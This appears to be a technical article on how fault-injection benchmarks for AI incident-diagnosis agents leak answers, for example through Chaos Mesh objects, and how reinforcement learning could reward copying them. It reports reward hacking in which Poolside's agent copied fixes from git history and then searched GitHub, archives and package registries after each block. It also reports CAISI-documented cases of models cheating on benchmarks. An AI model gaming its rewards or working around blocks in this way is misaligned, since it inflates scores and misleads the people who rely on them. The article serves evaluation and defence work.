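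The model assumes that the agent has only two strategies, every task contains a readable leak, honest diagnosis stays at 40%, and each update reflects the true average rewards without sampling noise. The step size is also arbitrary. If each update were a tenth as strong, the shortcut would need 71 updates to pass one half. The result of eight updates is therefore not a forecast for a real training run, but the model is useful for comparing cases.

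### Rarer leaks, smaller gaps and penalties

If p is the starting rate and g is the difference between the average rewards of the two strategies, the shortcut reaches one half after

n = ln((1 − p)/p) / g

updates. The table rounds n up to a whole number.

| Case | Gap g | Chance of a shortcut in a group of 16 | Updates to pass one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.55 | 28% | 8 |
| Starting rate of 0.1% | 0.55 | 1.6% | 13 |
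| Starting rate of one in a million | 0.55 | 0.0016% | 26 |
| Honest diagnosis succeeds 80% of the time | 0.15 | 28% | 26 |
| A check cancels the reward for 30% of copied answers | 0.265 | 28% | 15 |
| A check cancels the reward for 60% of copied answers | −0.02 | 28% | Never |

Making the shortcut 20 times rarer at the start adds only five updates, because the number of updates depends on the logarithm of the starting rate. This holds only if the shortcut turns up at all, since the algorithm can't reinforce something the agent never did. At a starting rate of one in a million, a training run of 10,000 groups would have about a 15% chance of containing even one example.

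The gap has a more direct effect, since halving it doubles the number of updates. It is probably widest on the hardest faults. Without noise, Codex correctly diagnosed 76.5% of the SREGym problems that Clark and colleagues ported from older benchmarks, but only 25.6% of those with new types of failure. If a leak gave the right answer 95% of the time in both sets, the gap would be 0.185 on the ported problems and 0.694 on the new ones. Starting at 2%, the shortcut would take over in 22 updates on the ported problems and six on the new ones. This case is hypothetical because SREGym hides its injectors, but it suggests that adding harder faults to a leaky benchmark would make training favour the leak more strongly.

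To remove the advantage of copying, a check must catch at least 58% of copying attempts if a caught attempt earns a reward of 0, or about 28% if it earns −1. These figures assume the check never flags an honest attempt. A check that covers only some of the leaks can also push the agent towards another shortcut. An agent that loses its reward for printing the NetworkChaos object might still earn it by reading the target's name in an event, and training would then favour reading the event.

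### Why the starting rate is not tiny

To use a leak, the agent has to see it and then submit what it saw. Seeing it takes little or no deliberate search, because listing objects and reading logs is routine work for a diagnostic agent. Clark and colleagues report that read-only kubectl commands make up 60–72% of tool calls in SREGym, and that `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs` together make up around 87% of those commands (81–89% depending on the agent). Multiplying the two shares for each agent shows that `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs` account for roughly 50–64% of all tool calls.

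In an unprotected cluster, the same commands can expose an injector's pods, events and annotations. Suppose each read has a 1% chance of showing a leak and the agent makes 20 reads before its first repair. The probability of seeing at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the agent copies what it finds in one in nine of the attempts where it sees a leak, it takes the shortcut in about 2% of all attempts, the rate in the original example.

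It is harder to estimate how often agents would use a leak they have seen, and two observations from Clark and colleagues suggest opposite answers. The first is that all the agents they tested were greedy, treating the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had to explain. In one problem, the front end of a demonstration shop lacked an environment variable. Stratus blamed a different deployment with a low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the tracing system, and neither inspected the front end. Such an agent would probably also stop at a chaos object if it found one early.

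Agents also sometimes ignore a decisive clue. In another problem, an invalid password kept a service from connecting to its database. During one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed a shortage of memory. An untrained agent could likewise read a chaos object and ignore it. Reinforcement learning can change this too, because it rewards agents for both looking in the right place and believing what they find there.

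### Time and token penalties

Developers who want fast, cheap agents may reduce the reward slightly for every second or token an agent uses. (A token is a short piece of text, and providers charge for language models by the token.) This penalty favours using a leak, because reading one leaked object is much quicker than investigating the fault.

In SREGym runs without noise, Claude Code took 292 seconds on average to submit a diagnosis, and Stratus took between 114 and 675 seconds depending on the model. The agents averaged between 0.4 and 2 million tokens per run, including the repair. Clark and colleagues report time and token use separately from success, so a slow success counts as much as a fast one unless the agent runs out of time.

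If a trainer instead deducts 0.1 from the reward for every 300 seconds, an honest diagnosis that takes 300 seconds loses 0.10, and one based on a leak found in 30 seconds loses 0.01. The reward gap in the original example grows from 0.55 to 0.64, and the agent starts taking the shortcut more than half the time on the seventh update instead of the eighth.

That is a small change, but the penalty matters more for an agent that is already good at diagnosis. If honest diagnosis also succeeded 95% of the time, the original gap would be zero and training would not favour the leak. With the time penalty, the gap is 0.09 because copying is faster, and the probability of taking the shortcut passes one half on the 44th update.

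The penalty may also make an agent less likely to discover a well-hidden leak, because it discourages commands that usually find nothing, such as listing every custom resource type. Once the agent has found a leak that works in many tasks, however, the penalty gives it a reason to check for it first.

### What happened at Poolside

The clearest account of a similar shortcut comes from a coding agent. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run for Laguna M.1, a model from the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro "leapt 20%" to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the reward's designers didn't intend.

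SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to resolve issues from real open-source projects. Each task contains a copy of the project from before the fix, but many copies also contained the later history, including the fix. In an example from Ansible, the agent needed three ordinary Git commands to get the reference solution. It searched all commit messages for a function name, picked a promising commit, and printed it.

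A leaked chaos object works in much the same way. It contains the complete answer, and the agent finds it with a tool it needs for honest work. SREs have good reasons to list the objects in a cluster, just as software engineers have good reasons to read a project's history.

After Poolside removed the extra history from the tasks, the agent turned to other sources. In one case it tried to clone the public repository of Django, the project it was working on, and search the history there. When the team blocked GitHub, agents looked through web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries. One tried to download an older release of a scientific library to read the function it was supposed to repair. Some of these attempts failed.

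Adams and colleagues also instructed the model in the prompt not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the Git history. In early tests on a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that was especially prone to reward hacking, this instruction reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

This sequence suggests that removing a leak makes one shortcut useless but may leave the agent with a more general habit of looking for a finished answer, which the two-strategy model leaves out. If so, the agent will start out exploiting the next leak at a higher rate than it did the first. A diagnostic agent that had learned to read NetworkChaos objects might respond to their removal by searching events, logs and old ReplicaSets. This is an inference from coding agents, and Adams and colleagues don't test it on diagnosis.

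They also don't report what share of the solved tasks involved copying, or whether the training tasks had the same leak as the benchmark. Without that information, it's unclear what training taught the model. It may have learned the Git shortcut directly, or it may have learned to search more widely and then happened to find the leak in the benchmark. The team found similar cases in agents other than Laguna. In a separate investigation, Kobe Chen and the developers of Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, found a Codex run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for a solution to a task about a text adventure game.

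Adams and colleagues conclude that outcome-based reward alone is no longer sufficient and that developers have to consider how an agent got its result. They support this with a link to an Anthropic paper on misalignment that emerges from reward hacking. A model that learns to game its reward in one setting might also misbehave in others, which is a wider concern than an inflated score. It is not known whether learning to read chaos objects would have this effect on a diagnostic agent.

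Reward hacking can happen without a leak. Scale Labs, the research group of the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, warned in September 2026 that a model trained against a judge with a rubric can earn rising scores while the quality of its answers falls. SREGym's judge uses a rubric of this kind, a nine-question checklist. Its 95% agreement with an expert was measured on diagnoses by agents that hadn't trained against it, and might fall after an agent has made thousands of training attempts to raise its score.

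### When training would miss the leak

Under the model above, reinforcement learning can find leaks in its tasks, but it won't necessarily find every one, because training could plausibly miss a leak in several ways.

- **The agent never sees the leak.** If its permissions block chaos objects and no copy exists elsewhere, it has nothing to reinforce.
- **Few tasks contain the leak.** Only 6 of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios use a Chaos Mesh schedule. If the agent tries the shortcut first and falls back on honest diagnosis at no cost when it finds nothing, the average gap is 0.55/6, or about 0.09. The shortcut then needs 43 updates instead of eight.
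- **Honest diagnosis improves faster.** Suppose its success rate rises steadily from 40% to 90% over the first eight updates. The shortcut reaches only 18% by then and passes one half on the 38th update.
- **The trainer keeps the model close to its starting point.** Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The drift penalty sets a ceiling on the shortcut. If the trainer multiplies a standard measure of drift by a weight β, the odds of the shortcut eventually settle at

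final odds = starting odds × exp(g/β).

With the original numbers and a penalty strength of β = 0.2, use of the shortcut levels off at 24% of attempts. With β = 0.05, it reaches 99.9%. A strong penalty therefore limits use of the shortcut, but it equally limits how much the agent can learn about honest diagnosis.

Training also involves far more attempts than evaluation. Clark and colleagues name a reinforcement learning environment as a clear next step for SREGym, in which each of its 3,623 combinations of fault and target could serve as a task. One pass through all of them in groups of 16 would produce about 58,000 attempts. Their evaluation has 2,160 runs, from four pairs of agent and model on 90 problems, with three runs each with and without noise. An exploit that an agent uses once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in the evaluation, but it would appear about six times in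 one training pass. A benchmark that shows no exploits in testing may therefore still be unsafe to train on.

The model might learn nothing general from six examples if each involved a different fault and a different command. It is much more likely to develop a habit of using a leak that sits in the same place in every task and appears through an ordinary command. A long training run with outcome-only rewards will probably find that kind of leak reliably. For other leaks, it is safer to say that training finds them often enough to make checking worthwhile.

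### Training reports on diagnostic agents

Researchers and companies already train diagnostic models with reinforcement learning. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) cites ThinkFL, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model locates failures. More recently, the monitoring software company Datadog launched Scout 1.0. According to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), Datadog trained the existing model GLM-5.3 Flash with reinforcement learning in simulated investigations with known causes. It built the simulations from past incidents and telemetry from real alerts, without using customer data.

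No public training report seems to document a diagnostic agent learning to read injection artifacts. Sugue doesn't mention leaks or shortcuts when describing Scout, or say how the simulations produce their failures. This omission is weak evidence either way. If Datadog replays recorded telemetry, there may be no chaos tool for the agent to find, although a simulation can have other telltale signs. If Datadog injects faults into a running system, the training tasks could contain the same artifacts as earlier benchmarks.

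Lowering cost was a central aim of the project. Datadog says that Scout's medium setting matched GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the company's target scenarios at an estimated three to eight times lower cost. Sugue doesn't report whether the training reward included a penalty for time or tokens, which would have strengthened the incentive to use any leak in the simulations.

Datadog claims that its own product, Scout, also beat GLM-5.3 Flash on SREGym. SREGym hides its injectors, so an agent couldn't have achieved that gain just by reading an injector's pod. The reported result is therefore consistent with real improvement in diagnosis.

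### What happens in production

An agent that has learned to look for the fault injector won't find one in an ordinary outage. It may have learned to fall back on honest diagnosis if some of its training tasks had no leak, but it had little reason to learn this if all of them did.

In the original example, the agent uses the shortcut in 94% of attempts after 12 updates and scores 92% on the test. With that same test score, its accuracy in production could range from roughly 2.5% to 40%, depending on what it does when it finds no leak. If it falls back on honest diagnosis, it gets 40% right, the same as before training. If it submits an unsupported guess instead, and those guesses are always wrong, it can succeed only in the 6% of attempts in which it investigates from the start, so it gets 2.5% right.

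An agent may also blame an injector that doesn't exist. In the SREGym run with slow responses at the hotel-booking site, the agent blamed a nonexistent network rule. It never restarted the affected programs, which was necessary to clear the slowdown, and never inspected the memory setting that had triggered the problem.

Clark and colleagues don't say which agent made this mistake, and they don't attribute it to training. But training on thousands of planted delays could teach an agent to make the same mistake in a real company, where an engineer could lose time looking for a rule that nobody created.

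Some companies run chaos experiments in production, so checking for them there is useful. The habit becomes harmful when the agent assumes any chaos object it finds is the cause, including one left over from last week's experiment. An agent trained only on tasks where the chaos object was the cause would have had no chance to learn that one can be present without being the cause.

Real incidents are therefore a better test of transfer than more planted faults. Datadog argues on its engineering blog that evaluating agents on real incidents is the most reliable way to ensure they can handle real environments. For Scout, the company built AlertEval, a test that combines real alerts and archived telemetry with engineers' written explanations. Datadog's own teams already use Scout on production alerts. A policy of looking for an injector should score poorly on AlertEval, since most real alerts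 don't involve one. Sugue doesn't report separate scores for AlertEval and the training simulations, so readers can't tell how much of Scout's improvement carried over to real alerts.

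## Measuring how much of a score comes from leaks

A higher score on planted faults can come from better diagnosis or from better use of leaks, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone. The tester can find out by changing what the agent can read and running it again. Kuvshinova and Jin did part of this with their own agent in June 2026, and their published figures are more informative than their headline result.

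### The audit by Kuvshinova and Jin

The agent converts an ITBench snapshot into a graph of Kubernetes objects, services and alerts, then visits the nodes one at a time. A language model labels each node as a root cause, an intermediate step, a symptom or unrelated. In the Chaos Mesh scenarios, one of these nodes is the injected object that counts as the correct answer.

On 23 scenarios, root-cause entity F1 rose from 0.6087 for an earlier version of the agent to 0.9130 for the audited version. Both versions had scenario-specific hints in their prompts, and the same model judged both. Kuvshinova and Jin decline to compare these figures with the ITBench reference agent's score of 0.164, because a different model judged that agent.

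They then removed the hints and ran the audited version again. For 19 scenarios, all three runs produced scores:

| Measure | Earlier version, with hints | Audited version, with hints | Audited version, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause entity F1 | 0.6842 | 0.9474 | 0.6958 |
| Root-cause reasoning | 0.6842 | 0.9474 | 0.7368 |
| Fault localization | 0.5263 | 0.5263 | 0.3684 |
| Propagation chain | 0.4092 | 0.4504 | 0.2881 |

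These averages don't show which scenarios changed. Summed over the 19 scenarios, the F1 scores total 13 for the earlier version, 18 for the audited version with hints, and 13.2 for the audited version without hints. The earlier version solved (scored an F1 of 1.0 on) none of the five scenarios that use Chaos Mesh, while the audited version solved all five, with or without hints.

If the earlier version got no partial credit on those five, both versions scored 13 points on the other 14 scenarios when they had hints. All of the improvement from 13 to 18 would then come from choosing chaos objects that were already in the graph. If the earlier version did get partial credit, a small part of the improvement could have come from the other 14 scenarios.

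The localization scores support this reading, because they stayed at 0.5263 while entity F1 rose by 26 percentage points. If the agent had become better at diagnosis, and not just at picking out the injector's object, it should also have become better at finding the first affected service.

The run without hints scored almost the same as the earlier version, and Kuvshinova and Jin conclude that most of the gain depended on the prompt. But the agent without hints scored up to five points higher than the earlier version on Chaos Mesh faults and nearly five points lower on the others, and these differences mostly offset each other in the total. The comparison is also uneven, because the earlier version still had its hints.

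The language model may have had help recognising chaos objects in the five solved cases, because the agent's code still contains constants specific to Chaos Mesh. The code also has a fallback rule that can name a visited node as the root cause when the model reaches no verdict. Kuvshinova and Jin wrote a script to count the answers that came from this rule, but they hadn't produced the count for these runs. Each set of results also comes from a single run, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

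### The run with the injector hidden

Kuvshinova and Jin also tested the agent on twelve Chaos Mesh scenarios with the injector hidden. They removed the injector objects from the evidence and made the first affected service the correct answer. The agent localized that service in eight scenarios and had a perfect entity F1 in five. In the eight where it localized the service, its propagation chains scored 0.755 on average.

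This is some evidence of real diagnostic ability, since the agent could no longer copy the name of the chaos object. All four of the agent's failures involved network partitions or faults in the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code. In these cases, the fault spreads towards a service that the affected one can no longer reach. The agent's chain builder can't yet output such a path, so at least part of the problem was in the code that assembles the answer.

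Subtracting these results from the five out of five in the main experiment would not give the leak's share of the score. The hidden run used twelve scenarios instead of five, had a different correct answer, and used a modified chain builder, which starts at the affected service and works back through its callers to the point where customer traffic enters. That design suits the new target, and the same people built the agent, chose the target and changed the builder.

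The sample is also small. The agent succeeded in eight of twelve attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 86% for the success rate. Kuvshinova and Jin call the run exploratory and exclude it from their main results. A proper comparison would run the agent on the same twelve scenarios with the chaos objects visible, using the new target and chain builder in both conditions.

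### A paired test on 60 tasks

In a paired test, the tester runs the same agent on the same faults twice, once with the injection artifacts visible and once with them hidden, and changes nothing else. Each task is its own control, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the result.

Suppose an agent solves 45 of 60 tasks with the artifacts visible and 27 with them hidden:

| | Solved when hidden | Failed when hidden | Total |
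|---|---|---|---|
| Solved when visible | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Failed when visible | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 27 | 33 | 60 |

The score falls from 75% to 45% when the artifacts are hidden. Only the 22 tasks whose results change help show whether hiding the artifacts matters, since the other 38 have the same result in both conditions. The agent loses 20 of the 22 and gains the other two. If hiding made no difference, a loss and a gain would be equally likely.

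An exact sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The number of ways to get zero, one or two gains is 1 + 22 + 231 = 254, out of 2²² possible sequences. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles the probability:

p = 2 × 254 / 2²² ≈ 0.00012.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. The score fell by 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 17 to 43. On balance, 18 of the 45 original successes, or 40%, depended on the artifacts.

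Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call this difference the Mislead gap,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where the two terms are the scores with and without the shortcut. In the example, G = 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. They report five cases from other kinds of task, with gaps between 0.447 and 1.00. The smallest came from science questions, where agents had been finding the source paper and transcribing its answer. These are individual cases in which a suitable comparison existed, so they don't indicate what the average gap would be on a diagnostic benchmark.

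Five scenarios are too few for this test. Even if an agent solved all five of ITBench's common Chaos Mesh cases with the objects visible and none with them hidden, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. With twelve scenarios and the same all-or-none result, it would be about 0.0005.

### What can distort the comparison

Agents don't always give the same answer twice. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) reports that identical reruns changed whether one model was correct on 8% of arithmetic questions, even at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. At that rate, about five of the 60 diagnoses would change between identical runs. Such changes should go in both directions about equally, so they add noise without creating a gap. Running the visible condition twice would measure this noise for a particular agent. If the tester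 repeats every task three times, the sign test should still count 60 tasks instead of 180, because repeated runs on one fault are not independent.

The agent must also be able to reach the correct answer in both conditions. If the oracle accepts only the chaos object, hiding that object makes the task impossible, and the score drops to zero however well the agent diagnoses the fault. In the shop example, the target would have to be "payment" in both runs.

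If some leaks stay visible, the measured gap will be too small, because an agent that can still find the target's name keeps its advantage in both conditions. Hiding too much makes the gap too large, because it also removes fair evidence. For example, if the tester blocks all events to conceal the injector's messages, the agent also loses failed health checks, and part of the drop in score will come from that loss.

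A drop in score doesn't by itself prove that the hidden material was a leak. *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took source code away from five models, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points. Source code is fair evidence, because on-call engineers can read it too. The paired test measures how much the score depends on the hidden material, but the counterfactual test is still needed to determine whether the agent should have had it.

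### Agents that see only the artifacts

The reverse experiment takes less work. The tester gives one agent the alert and the suspected artifacts, such as chaos objects, events and the ages of all deployments, but no request traces or application logs. A second agent gets only the alert. In a shop with 40 services, random guessing would find the right one 2.5% of the time. If the alert-only agent scores 10% and the agent with artifacts scores 70%, the artifacts give away the answer in most cases.

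A short script may be enough to run this check without a language model. The script could name as the root cause whatever a chaos object selects, the only deployment with a second ReplicaSet, or the newest object in the cluster. If a script like this scores well, the benchmark rewards a rule that would be useless in most real outages.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that audit AI agents, has a similar requirement. A planted fault counts as evidence only if a simple method that looks for traces of its construction can't trivially detect it. The first set of planted faults failed this requirement because each fault changed a recorded link between two steps of an agent's run, which broke a pattern that held in all the unedited runs. A simple check could therefore detect the faults perfectly. A second version removed this marker, but Zhao and colleagues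 still don't count its results as evidence, partly because their tests lacked the statistical power to show that the new faults met the requirement.

They also found a leak that nobody had planted. In one of their six sources of agent configurations, the permission a task needed always came first in the list. A rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. Pooling this source with the others would have hidden the problem, which is a good reason to run such scripts separately on each type of fault. An injector that always creates its objects in the same order could produce the same kind of leak.

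However, a high score for the artifact-only agent doesn't show that other agents use the leak. The ITBench agents of 2025 mostly failed even though an injector was visible to them. A low score doesn't show that the benchmark is free of useful leaks either, because an artifact can be useless alone but useful alongside other evidence. For example, an artifact-only agent with a list of two recently changed services can only guess which one caused the fault, but an agent that also has request traces could find out in one query. The check also covers only the artifacts the tester thought to include.

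### Decoy injectors

A decoy is a chaos object that doesn't cause the failure. In the shop, the tester could hide the real NetworkChaos object and create another that adds one millisecond of delay to the recommendation service's traffic. Its status would correctly show the fault as active, but a one-millisecond delay can't break checkout. An agent that blames recommendation has trusted the object without checking whether it could cause the symptoms.

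The useful comparison is between how often the agent blames the decoy's target when the decoy is present and how often it blames the same service when there is no decoy. If the agent blames the recommendation service in 1 of 60 tasks without the decoy and in 18 of 60 with it, the agent is following injectors. This comparison is more informative than a drop in score because it identifies what the agent relied on.

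In a snapshot, the tester can also leave the real object in place and change one detail. Suppose the tester changes the delay in the stored object to 230 milliseconds, while the telemetry shows a delay of 200. An agent that reports exactly 230 probably copied the number from the object. This test works only if the agent mentions the number, and a careful agent might notice the discrepancy and report both values.

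A related experiment suggests that agents' reactions to false information depend on whether they can check it. Adeniji and colleagues gave models a calculator that returned a plausible wrong value in 15% of calls, without warning them. Models often used a different value, frequently the correct one, without mentioning the error. Several models repeated some of their calculations. In a chemistry task, where the numbers came from a database and the models couldn't recompute them, no model repeated a calculation with the same calculator. A diagnostic agent can check a decoy against request traces, but it may not do so if the decoy looks authoritative.

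Decoys can miss reliance on leaks too. An agent might dismiss the harmless experiment on recommendation because one millisecond is obviously too little, yet still copy a real experiment whenever it finds one. Or it might ignore chaos objects and rely on old ReplicaSets. Testers should score only the final diagnosis, since looking into an active experiment is reasonable.

### Systems with no fault

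In a typical planted-fault task, the agent knows that something is wrong. Including tasks with no fault removes that certainty. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compare 13 benchmarks for operating or repairing software systems in *Incident-Arena* and find that only ORCA-bench fully includes cases in which changing nothing is correct. AIOpsLab partly includes them, while ITBench, SREGym and their own Incident-Arena don't.

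Traversal, a company that sells a diagnostic agent, built ORCA-bench with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Gong and colleagues ran an online shop of 19 services for six days and collected more than 50 GB of telemetry, which they turned into 1,079 tasks. According to Fu and colleagues, 884 of these involve an incident and 195 are controls without one. Some reports include the name of the failing service, and others mention only that users are having problems with the site. At medium difficulty, the best of the five models identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. With the vaguest reports, the best accuracy was 10%.

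Tests of agents seem to need such controls. Gong and colleagues found that the weakest model proposed an implausible root cause in roughly 40% of its incident investigations. A model that invents causes this readily for real incidents may well invent them for healthy systems too, and a test made up entirely of incidents would not reveal that.

A plain no-fault task can miss leaks, though, because an agent could list the chaos objects, find none, and correctly report that nothing is wrong. The absence of an injector would then be a leak as well. To avoid this, the tester can use a sham injection, in which the injector is installed, an experiment object exists and its events appear in the usual places, but nothing in the shop is disturbed. An agent that reports a network delay at payment in this healthy shop is fairly clearly relying on the injector's artifacts.

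Sham injections work less well for faults injected by editing settings, because old ReplicaSets from harmless changes are common in production and an engineer might also mistakenly blame one. No-fault tasks test whether an agent will blame something when nothing is wrong, but they don't measure how much of its score on real incidents came from leaks.

Fu and colleagues run a different control on repair tasks. Each task must pass when a program applies the known solution and fail when nobody does anything. The second condition catches injected faults that disappear on their own, such as a chaos experiment that ends too soon, which would let every agent pass without repairing anything.

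### Searching transcripts

Testers can also search the transcripts they already have, which record each command the agent ran and its output. Unlike the checks so far, this needs no new runs. For Chaos Mesh, testers might search the commands for `networkchaos` and the output for `chaos-mesh.org`. Searching only the commands would miss an agent that listed all events and found the injector's message among them.

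Keyword searches miss relevant passages even when they cover the whole transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluation groups, describes a search for model refusals in cybersecurity tests. Searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" found some refusals, but manual reading found others that were worded differently. The guide recommends reading a sample of the runs that a search did not flag, and looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps. For a diagnostic agent, that might be a correct answer after three commands.

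The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses language models to read transcripts and look for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system. Three reviewer models receive the full transcript, its score and a description of the intended solution. They also get a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

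Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks that CAISI searched. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 used an answer or walkthrough from the internet to solve a challenge three times, and o3, an older OpenAI model, did so once. On 498 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific security flaw, several models produced the required effect without using that flaw. For example, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding.

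Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and every guess failed.

The case most similar to a leaked injection artifact was a Cybench solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file, where agents found it. None of these tests involved diagnostic agents, and the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't indicate how often a current agent would read a chaos object.

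People at CAISI confirmed every reported success, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers flagged too many legitimate solutions as unintended when they didn't know the intended solution, and became more reliable when they did. A reviewer of the shop's transcripts would similarly need to know that a slow request trace is the expected evidence and the NetworkChaos object is not.

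Transcripts can't show everything an agent used. An agent could recognise a planted fault by its perfectly steady delay, and the transcript would show only that it had read ordinary response times. Some models also don't reveal their full reasoning. Adeniji and colleagues used an automatic detector to label whether a model had checked its work, and the labels agreed only weakly with human judgements (Cohen's kappa of 0.29). The detector looked for repeated tool calls, so it missed corrections that the model made silently.

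### Seeing an artifact and relying on it

A transcript can show that the agent saw a leak without showing that the leak produced the answer. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 opened later changes in a project's history but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

Shao and colleagues' audit method, HackDetect, separately checks whether the benchmark exposed something useful, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. It doesn't count a score as misleading if the agent read a hidden file but didn't use it in its submission. On a small test set that included such runs, HackDetect agreed with all 21 human labels. On 53 science transcripts, 94% of the runs it flagged were real cases of copying, but it found only 76% of the copied answers.

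The middle step is harder for diagnosis. A copied program often resembles its source line by line, but the answer "network delay at payment" looks the same whether the agent got it from a chaos object or from request traces. If the agent wrote that payment was the likely cause before it opened the object, it probably used the object as confirmation. An answer that includes the name `exp-0417`, or states the delay more exactly than the telemetry allows, suggests copying.

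*TriFleetRCA* (2026), which tests diagnostic models on a live Kubernetes cluster, credits an answer only if a cited line of evidence contains the fault signal. This separates supported answers from lucky guesses, but like other evidence rules, it catches copied answers only if the injector's own records don't count as evidence. The testbed also limits the logs to a window around the injection, so that evidence from one trial can't leak into the next. This is sensible, but the agent may be able to infer from the window roughly when the fault began.

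Combining a transcript search with the paired test gives a better estimate than either alone. Suppose the search covers the 45 successes with visible artifacts in the earlier example and finds this:

| | Still solved when hidden | Failed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read a chaos object | 10 | 19 |
| No read found | 15 | 1 |

The agent read a chaos object in 29 of its 45 successes (64%), but it also solved ten of those 29 tasks without the leak. A tester with only the transcripts might attribute all 29 successes to the leak. In some of the ten, the agent may have ignored the object it read, and in others it may have copied an answer that it could have worked out. The single loss without a recorded read could be noise or a leak that the search missed.

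These counts don't depend on whether the agent meant to cheat. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, not what the model intended, because an unintended solution makes the score misleading either way. It cites a test by Scale AI in which models had been looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking the website that hosted many of those answers lowered performance by about 15%.

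For the agent in the example, the fairest estimate of its ability on these 60 faults is the 45% it scored with the artifacts hidden. The 64% is useful for deciding whether to train it on the same tasks. An agent that opens chaos objects this often would have many chances to learn the shortcut during training, even on faults it could have diagnosed without them.

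## Hiding the injector and removing its traces

If an agent opens chaos objects in most of its successful runs, the builder has to remove or hide those objects before anyone trains on the tasks. It makes sense to start with defences that keep the injector from leaving traces, because there is then less to filter out.

### Planting a real defect

A builder can avoid having to hide a chaos experiment by breaking the shop another way, such as giving the shipping service a wrong address. The injector makes one edit and exits, so there is no NetworkChaos object, chaos event or netem rule for the agent to find. The injector doesn't need a pod either. In the SREGym instructions from Clark and colleagues, the user starts the benchmark as a Python program that connects to an existing cluster, and a program like that can edit Kubernetes objects from outside.

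Clark and colleagues say they avoid placing a chaos-engineering pod in the environment because agents would easily identify it. They also want faulty values to be realistic instead of random. In one example, the program that manages a TiDB database can't start because its image is called `pingcap/tidb-operatorr`, with an extra "r". An engineer could easily make that typo but would be much less likely to type `quote:0000`.

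Old software bugs are another source of believable faults. *sregym rfc2*, a contributor's account of building an SREGym problem, starts from a Kubernetes bug. When a pod failed to start because it lacked the credentials to download its image, Kubernetes gave no warning. Its developers later added one. In the SREGym version, the agent must find out why the download fails, locate the missing credentials and repair the pods. The evidence is fair because the same mistake would cause the same failure in a company's cluster.

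Planting a defect still leaves records of the edit, such as an old ReplicaSet, and it limits which faults the builder can choose. To slow payment down without netem, the builder could give it too little processor time, but then payment's own work would take longer and the request traces would point to a different cause. A scheduling mistake that places payment in a data centre on another continent would be a closer match. The delay would still be in the network, and an engineer could fix it by moving the pod. But this needs a cluster that spans continents, which costs more than a netem rule, and the builder couldn't set the delay to exactly 200 milliseconds.

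Some faults need an injector that stays active, so the builder has to hide it. SREGym imitates hardware and operating-system faults with eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel, and with dm-dust, a kernel module that makes a disk appear to have bad blocks. An agent with administrator rights on the node could list both.

### Separate credentials and permission rules

The simplest way to hide an injector is to give it one Kubernetes account and the agent another. Kubernetes checks each request against the roles of the account that sent it, a system called role-based access control (RBAC). This role would let an agent read common objects in the shop's namespace and nothing else:

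```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: diagnostic-agent
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: ["", "apps"]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "services", "configmaps",
              "events", "deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

RBAC rules can only grant access, so a builder can't write "everything except NetworkChaos" and has to list the permitted types. The list above excludes chaos objects, but it also excludes nodes and the custom resources of ordinary software. An agent investigating a TiDB failure, for example, needs to read TiDB's object types, so the builder has to extend the list for each application.

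Even a careful list leaves gaps. By default, Kubernetes lets any logged-in account see which object types exist, so `kubectl api-resources` would still print "networkchaos". An agent can also tell from the error message whether a type exists, because a request to list a forbidden type returns a permission error, while a request for a missing type returns an error that the type doesn't exist. Either clue shows that the cluster has a chaos tool, but not what the tool is doing.

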